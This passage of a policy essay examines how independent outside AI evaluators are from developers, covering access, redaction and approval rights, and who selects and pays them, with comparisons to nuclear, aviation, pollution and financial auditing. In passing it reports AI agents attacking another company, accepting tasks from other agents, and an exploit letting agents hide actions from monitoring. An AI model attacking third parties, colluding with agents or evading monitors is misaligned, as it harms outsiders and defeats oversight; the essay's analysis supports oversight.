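The idea still seems useful for judging work such as the OpenAI investigation. The investigators chose their own methods, but OpenAI controlled the transcripts, the credits and the analyst model, and could have withdrawn any of them. On the researchers' scale, that would probably count as partial independence. Money alone would not end this dependence on developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR could perhaps raise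 money for its own tokens, but it would still depend on developers for access to their internal logs.

### Equal access, reasons for refusal and continuous presence

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should get the same access as employees who do similar work, either the developer's risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers. The parties then don't have to list every system and document in advance, which is hard to do before the evaluator knows what exists. Evaluators can also challenge an unreasonable limit by arguing that if the company's own assessors need a log to judge a risk, an outside assessor needs it too.

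Giving outside evaluators the same access as a developer's own staff does not ensure that the access is adequate. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the main model in the Hugging Face attack either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI may have had excellent security reasons for this, but the investigators could not examine the model most important to their work, and equal access would not have helped them. A developer could also give its internal assessors poor access and then offer outsiders the same.

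Under the proposal, the developer would grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and would tell the evaluator that reason. The evaluator could then report, for example, that the developer had withheld certain logs to protect customers' privacy, and readers could judge how much this weakened the evaluator's conclusions. The developer would still decide whether its own reason was good enough. Evaluators also can't request a document they don't know exists, which is an argument for letting them attend meetings and read internal messages.

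The researchers also want evaluators to be present continuously, with closer investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Monitoring systems change so often that findings soon become outdated, and a fixed deadline discourages evaluators from starting on a surprising lead in the final week. Developers who can choose the date of each review may also schedule it for when they expect favorable findings. The main drawback of continuous presence is that evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for years tend to befriend them, which could weaken the evaluators' independence. Charnock and colleagues suggest that co-workers based elsewhere should periodically review the embedded team's findings, which would require the developer to let more people see the evidence than Anthropic did in the pilot.

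US nuclear inspectors have long had this kind of access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and Section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations requires the operator to give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with the rules on security and radiation. Charnock and colleagues propose something close to this for AI, but the nuclear inspectors have a legal right to their access. METR has also had roughly the same access at Anthropic since October as the company's risk assessors, but it has this access because Anthropic offered it.

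International nuclear inspectors have weaker rights. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends them to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. The country must approve each inspector and may send its own representatives along. Embedded AI evaluation is currently closer to this arrangement, since the developer has a say in who comes and what they may see, although the agency can at least make unannounced visits. American meat inspection gives companies a stronger incentive to cooperate. They may not slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present, so locking the inspector out would stop production, whereas an AI developer that refuses access can usually keep working.

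### Developers' reasons for limits

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason to limit outsiders' access. Evaluators inside a company may overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and could later take what they know to a competitor. The federal court for northern California has strict rules for a similar problem in patent cases. The other side's reviewers read source code on its owner's secured computers, may not take copies away, and leave a record of every inspection. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar controls for AI, along with a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor. If the wait is long enough, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can change jobs at once. For training material that is sensitive mainly in bulk, the developer could let evaluators examine a random sample.

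Security is a more serious concern, because anyone who stole an evaluator's login might steal a model or remove its safeguards. But this is a stronger argument against remote access than against embedded evaluators, who can work on company laptops in a locked room. Logging what they open would help detect misuse, but it would also show the developer what they suspected, and a manager could start preparing an answer. The developer could reduce this problem by letting only its security staff see the logs, not the team under assessment.

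Lawyers may worry that a document given to an evaluator could later have to be produced in court. An American court did order the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require evaluators to warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but it cannot eliminate the risk. Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to accept that risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

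Evaluation also disrupts work. Staff have to answer evaluators' questions, and test attacks on a live monitoring system can set off false alarms. Developers can label the evaluators' traffic so that staff recognise it, appoint one person to coordinate requests, and let evaluators test checkpoints during training so that the tests do not delay a release. The disruption should also be weighed against the harm from failures an evaluator might prevent. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

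## Control over what evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators usually show the developer a draft before they publish. Depending on the contract, the developer may be able to block the report or only to correct a wrong number.

### From correcting a number to stopping a report

Suppose an evaluator attacks a developer's monitor, the software used to catch misbehaving AI agents, and drafts this finding: "The monitor missed 12 of 40 attacks because it reads only the first 50,000 tokens of a session, and all 12 came later."

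The weakest power a developer can have over an evaluator's publication is to check its facts. For example, if the evaluator reports that a monitor missed 12 attacks, the developer might point to an overlooked log showing that the monitor flagged one of them, and the evaluator would change the number to 11. The correction makes the verdict more accurate, and the evaluator still decides what counts as a mistake.

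A right to comment lets the developer dispute a report's findings as well as correct its errors. For example, if an evaluator reports a failure that appears only in very long sessions, the developer might say that few real sessions run that long and ask the evaluator to move the finding to an appendix, but the evaluator can refuse. Comments are often useful because developers know their own systems best, and they do little harm if the evaluator can refuse requests without fear of consequences.

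Redaction gives the developer control over part of the evaluator's text. The developer might delete the figure of 50,000 tokens because an attacker could learn from it exactly how long to wait. Readers would still see the conclusion, but they would lose a detail that would help them judge how serious the fault is and how easily an engineer could fix it.

A developer with the right to approve an evaluator's report can bargain over every word, even without proposing changes itself. If the developer keeps withholding approval and the model is due out in a week, the evaluator may offer to replace "missed" with "did not consistently flag". That wording softens the finding, though every number in the report could still be correct.

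A developer can in effect veto a report by never approving it. Vetoes distort the public record even when every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators complete 20 evaluations, six of them alarming, and developers block four of the alarming reports. Readers will see 16 reports, two of them alarming, so the rate will look like one in eight when it is three in ten. Evaluators can limit the damage if they are free to say that an evaluation took place, because people will then ask about the missing report. Charnock and colleagues list this bare statement as one option for disclosure. It reveals far less than a summary or a detailed report, but it would be very useful where a developer holds a veto.

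### What OpenAI's contracts allowed

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside evaluators. One excerpt allows evaluators to publish research based on their work only if OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. The company said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cited METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 as an example of work published after such a review.

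The contracts define confidential information broadly enough to include the outputs of any unreleased OpenAI model and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using it. An evaluator's own test results were therefore OpenAI's confidential information, at least until the release. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential too, which would stop an evaluator from telling readers how much control it had accepted. A third excerpt exempts research results that come from the publicly released version of a model. An evaluator could use this exemption to repeat its tests after the release, but the decision that the tests might have influenced would already have been made.

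Readers may also see an evaluator's work only through the developer's summary, in which the developer chooses what to emphasize. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these teams would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and it said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information, including a finding that the model met the "Critical" threshold. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such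 a right makes a reassuring report weaker evidence even if the developer never abuses it, because the developer could have blocked an alarming one.

### The promises of September and the talks of October

In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. According to two people familiar with the talks, both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

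Reuters did not name these people or print the terms under discussion, so it is hard to know how strict the proposed control was. It did see one contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly ask this of firms they work with, and the clause resembles clauses OpenAI published a year earlier.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information,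 and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies only partly contradict the report. Anthropic confirmed it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve full reports, but a right to redact can also be broad if the developer decides what is confidential.

Anthropic has a reasonable motive for the distinction, since a new firm may misread a result or fail to recognise a secret. But a right to comment would address misreadings and a right to redact would protect secrets, so neither problem requires approval of the whole text. A new firm is also more likely to yield to pressure from Anthropic. If Anthropic decides when the firm has earned better terms, the firm has a reason to be agreeable until then. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, may be in this position if the two had not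 worked together before. The details of how Faculty would report were not yet settled.

Evaluators had already set out minimum conditions in September, in a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. Independent control of findings would rule out a developer veto, and probably developer approval of the text, but would still let developers check facts and comment. Protection from retaliation also matters for publication, because evaluators who control every word may still soften a report to keep their access. A contract could forbid a developer to end an assessment early over an unwelcome finding, but it is much harder to write a clause that requires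 the developer to invite the same evaluator back.

### Terms published since

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot at OpenAI that had ended in August, before either company made its promise. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

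The summary still contained bad news, including an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators also explained that the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. That is a fair reason for publishing a short summary, but it does not justify hiding redactions, because readers who cannot see where material was removed cannot tell whether something worse is missing.

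Apollo Research got better terms in November. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may request that confidential information be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

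Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An engineer who says that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend may be wrong, so it is sensible to look for confirmation. But when Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked, and it may well guess who, because it approves the staff that Apollo can speak to. An engineer who expects this may not tell Apollo about the monitor at all.

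Transluce has stricter limits and cannot publish results about internal-only models, according to thezvi. This gap is significant because about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted by ITPro, that public reporting from independent assessments can give people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks, but Transluce's terms would prevent it from reporting publicly on that kind of model.

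Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) raises the further objection that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. (The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Access may have to vary with the task, but there is less reason to vary the right to publish.

### How METR and Redwood edited their OpenAI report

The August report on the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example of a developer influencing an evaluator's text. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. That power is far broader than a right to remove listed secrets.

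The investigators negotiated with OpenAI over the wording used to mark the redactions. They also stated on the first page that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the investigators would have had to change this statement. They could therefore warn readers that something was missing without revealing what it was.

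Some of the redactions were probably minor. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures about the volume of data.

A more troubling redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the attack. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from other agents. A developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and they may also be the best explanation of why a model misbehaves. A developer that redacts them to keep them from competitors also protects itself from criticism. A person with knowledge of past dealings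 told Reuters that this overlap between intellectual property and evidence of risk can lead to arguments.

Less detailed information may sometimes be enough. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator could report that the developer "rewarded agents for working together in at least a tenth of training tasks" without describing the tasks. Readers would learn about a possible cause, and competitors would learn much less than from the original details. This would not work if even the rough figure needed to stay secret, as it might for the speed of a company's research.

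OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and in response METR and Redwood made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such edits can influence which facts a reader remembers, even when they don't change any facts. "About 700 agents attacked another company" has a different effect in the first sentence than on the twentieth page. Many of the edits may have been improvements, and readers could judge them if evaluators published the developer's comments with the final text.

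METR also acknowledged in a footnote that two concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report: its work depends on strong relationships with developers, and the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. The investigators said they nevertheless stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI asked for gentler treatment in return for future access. It did not need to, because the investigators could predict how companies might react and adjusted the report themselves. They therefore had no instruction to refuse or expose. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

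METR's motive was public-spirited, and it was unusually candid, whereas the immigration officials in Accardi's second case denied that their superior had influenced them. A slightly softer report may even do more good if it leads to five more investigations. But evaluators could reason the same way after every incident, so reports could regularly be a little milder than the evidence warrants. Readers can see from METR's footnote which way the pressure ran, but they can't work out how much difference it made.

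### How air accident investigators handle comments

Air accident investigators also depend on technical help from companies with a stake in the outcome. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules for these investigations in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and its investigators must have unrestricted authority over how they conduct it.

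Air accident investigators send a draft of the final report to the other countries involved, such as the one where the manufacturer is based, and should also let the airline and the manufacturer comment. The other countries have 60 days to respond. If one does, the investigating country must either amend the draft to include the substance of its comments or, if the commenting country wishes, append them to the report. The other countries cannot delete a finding or hold back the report.

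The procedure does not always go smoothly. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought that Ethiopia's draft report on the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, linked to an outdated version of the board's comments instead of appending the current ones. The board then published its comments itself. Both countries had a stake in the findings, because Boeing is an American company and the Ethiopian government owns the airline, but readers could compare the two accounts.

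Annex 13 also protects sensitive records such as cockpit voice recordings, which investigators may include in the final report only when they are relevant to the analysis. Relevance is therefore a reason to publish sensitive material under Annex 13, whereas OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the Hugging Face report, however relevant it was.

An AI developer could accept similar terms by contract. But air accident investigators, like American nuclear inspectors, have legal powers, so they have less reason than AI evaluators to worry that a harsh report will keep them out of the next investigation.

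### Terms that would protect a verdict

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. A contract could list the permitted grounds for redaction, such as customers' personal data, instructions that would help someone build a weapon, unfixed security flaws, and specified training methods. "Nonpublic information" is too broad a ground because it covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees.

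A deadline would prevent a developer from blocking publication by never finishing its review. Annex 13's 60 days may be too long for AI, because a developer could release a model and its successor in that time. A contract might allow 14 days, after which the evaluator could publish. For security flaws, a delay is often better than a permanent redaction. The developer could hold back the details until it fixes the flaw or until a fixed date, whichever comes first. In the invented example, the evaluator would report the missed attacks immediately and the 50,000-token limit later.

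The evaluator should also be able to disclose material redactions in its own words. METR and Redwood had to negotiate how they described redactions in August, and in the October summary they could not independently disclose them. A short note such as "The developer removed the main evidence for this conclusion" reveals no secrets and lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

The developer and the evaluator will still disagree about some passages, and a neutral referee could settle these disputes. Both sides would appoint the referee, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, before the work starts, and the referee would have the same duty of confidentiality as the evaluator. The referee would read each disputed passage and decide within a few days whether it falls under one of the listed grounds. The developer would have to convince someone who does not need its goodwill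 that the passage contains a real secret, and the evaluator could not publish a secret merely by calling it important.

A referee for redaction disputes can rule only on what an evaluator has written. If an evaluator leaves out a criticism in order to be invited back, the developer has nothing to redact, so no dispute reaches the referee. Evaluators will face this pressure as long as the developer decides who gets the next assessment.

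## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer can get a more favorable verdict by choosing who evaluates its model. If five honest evaluators would rate the model's danger at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, a developer that has read their earlier reports can hire the one who would say 2. That rating is sincere and nobody ordered it, but it is three points below the average of the five.

Money can also change what an evaluator says. The prospect of future work usually matters more than the fee for the current report, because an evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a reason to become known as easy to work with. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that assessors may hold shares in the company, receive bonuses linked to its performance or later take a job there. Shares are an awkward problem in AI because some of the people best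 able to test models used to work for the developers and usually have to wait before they can sell. An evaluator with $500,000 in shares they can't yet sell knows that an alarming report could reduce their value, even if no manager mentions it.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether the way evaluators are chosen and paid affects their verdicts comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

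Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants that reported a payment paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

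Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 of them under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
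- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

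Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They seldom bothered to invent a very clean plant. They preferred figures just under the limit, which were presumably less likely to attract attention. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles:

| System | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Back-check readings at 75–100% of the limit |
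|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to roughly 5 per cent. The table shows that some auditors were still misreporting their figures.

Several firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This comparison is less certain when limited to readings the researchers could match with a back-check, because far fewer readings qualify. Still, it suggests that asking who hires an evaluator may be more useful than asking whether the evaluator has integrity.

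About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions again and found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of it. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is consistent with the regulator's behavior, since it mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system contributed to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

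The experiment tested the reforms as a package, with a sample too small to show how much each part contributed. Some parts would probably fail alone. If a central pool paid the auditor but the plant still chose one, the plant could shop for a lenient auditor. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. The bonuses may have had an effect, because reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. But nobody randomised that change, and something else might have happened at the same time.

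### From hundreds of plants to a handful of developers

Gujarat's plants could not lawfully refuse an audit and risked closure if they submitted none, though each year more than a quarter of those in the study either submitted none or claimed that the rule did not apply to them. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can usually decline to provide the model. Random assignment therefore needs a legal duty to accept the evaluator, or at least a contract that the developer signs before it knows which evaluator it will get.

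The shortage of evaluators also makes random assignment difficult. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to do the same job. SecureBio specialises in biology and METR in what AI agents can do by themselves, so choosing between them at random would often send the wrong team. Choosing at random among the two or three organisations qualified for a particular test would still be worthwhile, because a lenient report would no longer improve anyone's chance of the next contract. Assignments would have to be fairly long. Duflo and colleagues make this point about financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's internal systems are probably no easier to learn.

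Back-checks are harder to copy. An engineering college can sample the same outlet with the same instruments, and a second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the automated tests on the same version of a model. But no instrument measures how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. If a bonus depended on two evaluators' opinions matching, each would have a reason to say what they expected the other to say.

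AI evaluation also starts from a better position, so a similar reform would probably have a smaller effect. Some of Gujarat's auditors sold reports on measurements they had never taken, whereas METR and Redwood Research have published findings of serious flaws in the systems of developers who gave them access.

A small market could help in one way, since Duflo and colleagues think reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate when there are few of them. But they add that in recent American history reputation alone has not been enough, even in very concentrated markets such as credit ratings, where three agencies dominate. According to research they cite, one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. Both teams presumably shared the agency's reputation, but the team that issued the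 ratings was closer to the paying customer.

### American financial auditors after Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors under the act, but it changed who inside the company does this and what other services the auditor may sell to the company.

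Under the Act, the audit committee of a listed company's board appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The committee's members must be independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company. The chief executive and finance director therefore cannot on their own dismiss the auditor that checks their figures. The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, because it would then be checking its own work. The audit committee must approve most other services in advance.

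Two further rules address familiarity between auditors and their clients. The first requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but according to Duflo and colleagues Congress did not adopt the idea. The second rule is a one-year cooling-off period. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year, the firm can't audit the company.

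The Act also bans officers and directors of a company, and people acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. When the SEC adopted its detailed rule in 2003, its examples included offering an auditor future contracts and threatening to cancel existing ones over a disagreement about the accounts. In the invented case about biology tests, a manager answers an unwelcome draft with a hint about next year's partners. If the draft were a financial audit, the manager would risk breaking this ban.

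An AI developer could adopt most of these rules by contract. OpenAI's board already has a safety and security committee, which could take over hiring evaluators from the managers who want to release a model. However, an audit committee has a reason to want the truth, because it represents shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not own shares in the developer. Directors who serve the shareholders might therefore still prefer a lenient evaluator, so a safety committee would need members with a duty to people outside the company.

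The ban on improper influence would also be harder to apply. A court can compare accounts with accounting standards to decide whether they are misleading, but no similar standards exist for a verdict that a risk is low. A contract could avoid this difficulty by forbidding the conduct itself, for example by barring the developer from mentioning future work between the first draft and publication.

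### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an Accenture business that will attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic cited the urgency of the work as the reason and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

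Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic may be a larger conflict of interest than the fee. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell Claude to Accenture's clients. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment so far. The companies also agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products. Accenture advertises a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, that it launched with Anthropic.

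Faculty would therefore be reporting on a product that its parent company, Accenture, sells. If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards were weak, Accenture's consultants might have to explain the finding to banks and hospitals they had advised to buy Claude. American rules bar a financial auditor from most direct business relationships with a client, so a firm with these ties almost certainly could not audit Anthropic's accounts. The ties also appear to breach a condition in the evaluators' public letter, quoted in The Straits Times, that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.

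Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It can afford to lose the evaluation contract, which a small research group might not survive, and it would suffer badly if it declared a model safe and the model then harmed its clients. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before a similar one with Anthropic. Working with both gives Accenture less reason to favour one developer over the other, but it also gives Accenture a large stake in companies continuing to buy frontier AI. Finding that one product is worse than its rival would cost Accenture much less than finding that neither is safe enough.

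Accenture could make Faculty's evaluators more independent by having them report to people with no responsibility for selling Claude, and by promising that their pay and promotion would not depend on the partnership. But the evaluators and the people selling Claude would still answer to the same chief executive and shareholders.

### METR without a fee

METR worked unpaid at OpenAI and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. Its ability to pay its staff next year therefore doesn't depend directly on whether OpenAI liked the report.

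A developer can still choose an evaluator that refuses a fee. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Indian Express that the company had invited the researchers (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). OpenAI could have invited someone else, or no one. METR took no fee but acknowledged worrying about future invitations.

Personal and philanthropic ties can also affect an evaluator's independence. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. These connections are not evidence that anyone changed a verdict, but an evaluator that refuses company money can still have them. Donors who give because they fear AI might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one, so philanthropic funding could bias an evaluator in the opposite direction from a developer's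 fee.

Anthropic plans to use evaluators with different sources of money until pooled funding exists, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. This could produce useful evidence if Faculty and METR separately assessed the same safeguard. If they disagreed, readers would know where to look more closely, though the disagreement would not prove that the fee had influenced Faculty, since the two teams differ in many other ways.

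### Limits on shares and revenue

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules similar to those for financial auditors. The lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the developer and should disclose indirect conflicts, which could include shares in another company that owns part of the developer. Everyone else on the team should disclose any direct equity they hold. The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and restrictions on auditors selling the developer other services. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if audits became mandatory, though the proposed rules would also restrict them.

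The rules allow for the shortage of experts. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor while someone without a conflict of interest leads the audit. That seems a reasonable compromise as long as the leader understands the work well enough to challenge it. Otherwise, the leader would be issuing the former employee's opinion as the audit's verdict.

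A limit on revenue from one client is harder to apply. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same amount from each would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent and eleven to stay under 10. Only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and add that evaluators could also take on customers other than frontier developers.

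Revenue limits are good at detecting dependence on a fee, but they can miss a serious conflict such as a shared product. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture as fees, at $200 million a year, the fees would be less than 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue. Accenture would easily pass either test, while a nonprofit with an income of $10 million would fail the looser one after a single contract worth $1.6 million.

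Brundage and colleagues argue that standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. When every evaluator negotiates separately, a developer can pick the one that accepts the least access or the weakest right to publish. If the same minimum terms applied to everyone, the developer could still look for a lenient evaluator, but it could not get terms below the minimum by choosing one that is desperate for work.

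### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund so that developers don't pay their evaluators directly. Each large AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, move them to a different developer after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

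This is close to Gujarat's central pool, except that a committee assigns the evaluators instead of a lottery. A committee can match a biology team to a biology question, but a developer can lobby it. Drawing lots from a shortlist of qualified candidates would keep most of the advantages of both methods.

The formula for contributions would have to count rent as well as capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending of its own. A voluntary fund would also depend on its contributors' collective goodwill. No single company could buy a favorable report, but if assessors began to delay releases across the industry, all the companies might agree to reduce the contribution rate. Fixing contributions several years in advance would make that harder.

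Anthropic says it eventually wants funding of this sort, a position that The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces to a policy framework the company published in June 2026. A full industry fund would take time to set up, which is a fair reason for paying Accenture directly at first but a weaker reason for also choosing the evaluator. Anthropic could have put the first year's money into a trust and asked a neutral party to choose the evaluator.

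### What laws and agreements say

How much selection and payment matter can depend on whether the law lets a developer reject an evaluator. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315, passed in early 2026, among the transparency laws Anthropic supported, along with one in California and one in New York. He says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Disclosure lets outsiders ask who tested a model and on what terms, but it does not make the tester less dependent on the developer.

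California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general was to consider each body's independence from the AI industry and could withdraw the designation. Developers would decide whether to apply for a certificate, which would give them some protection in lawsuits, and would presumably pay for the assessment. If they could also choose among several bodies, the bodies would compete for customers who want to pass. Gujarat's regulator could also disqualify dishonest auditors, but under the old system that power did not stop auditors from reporting what plants wanted.

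Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would have made auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit that state law required, and would have let people report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. A public register could help a developer's critics find out whether an auditor has a history of complaints. Registration alone would not change who hires or pays the auditor.

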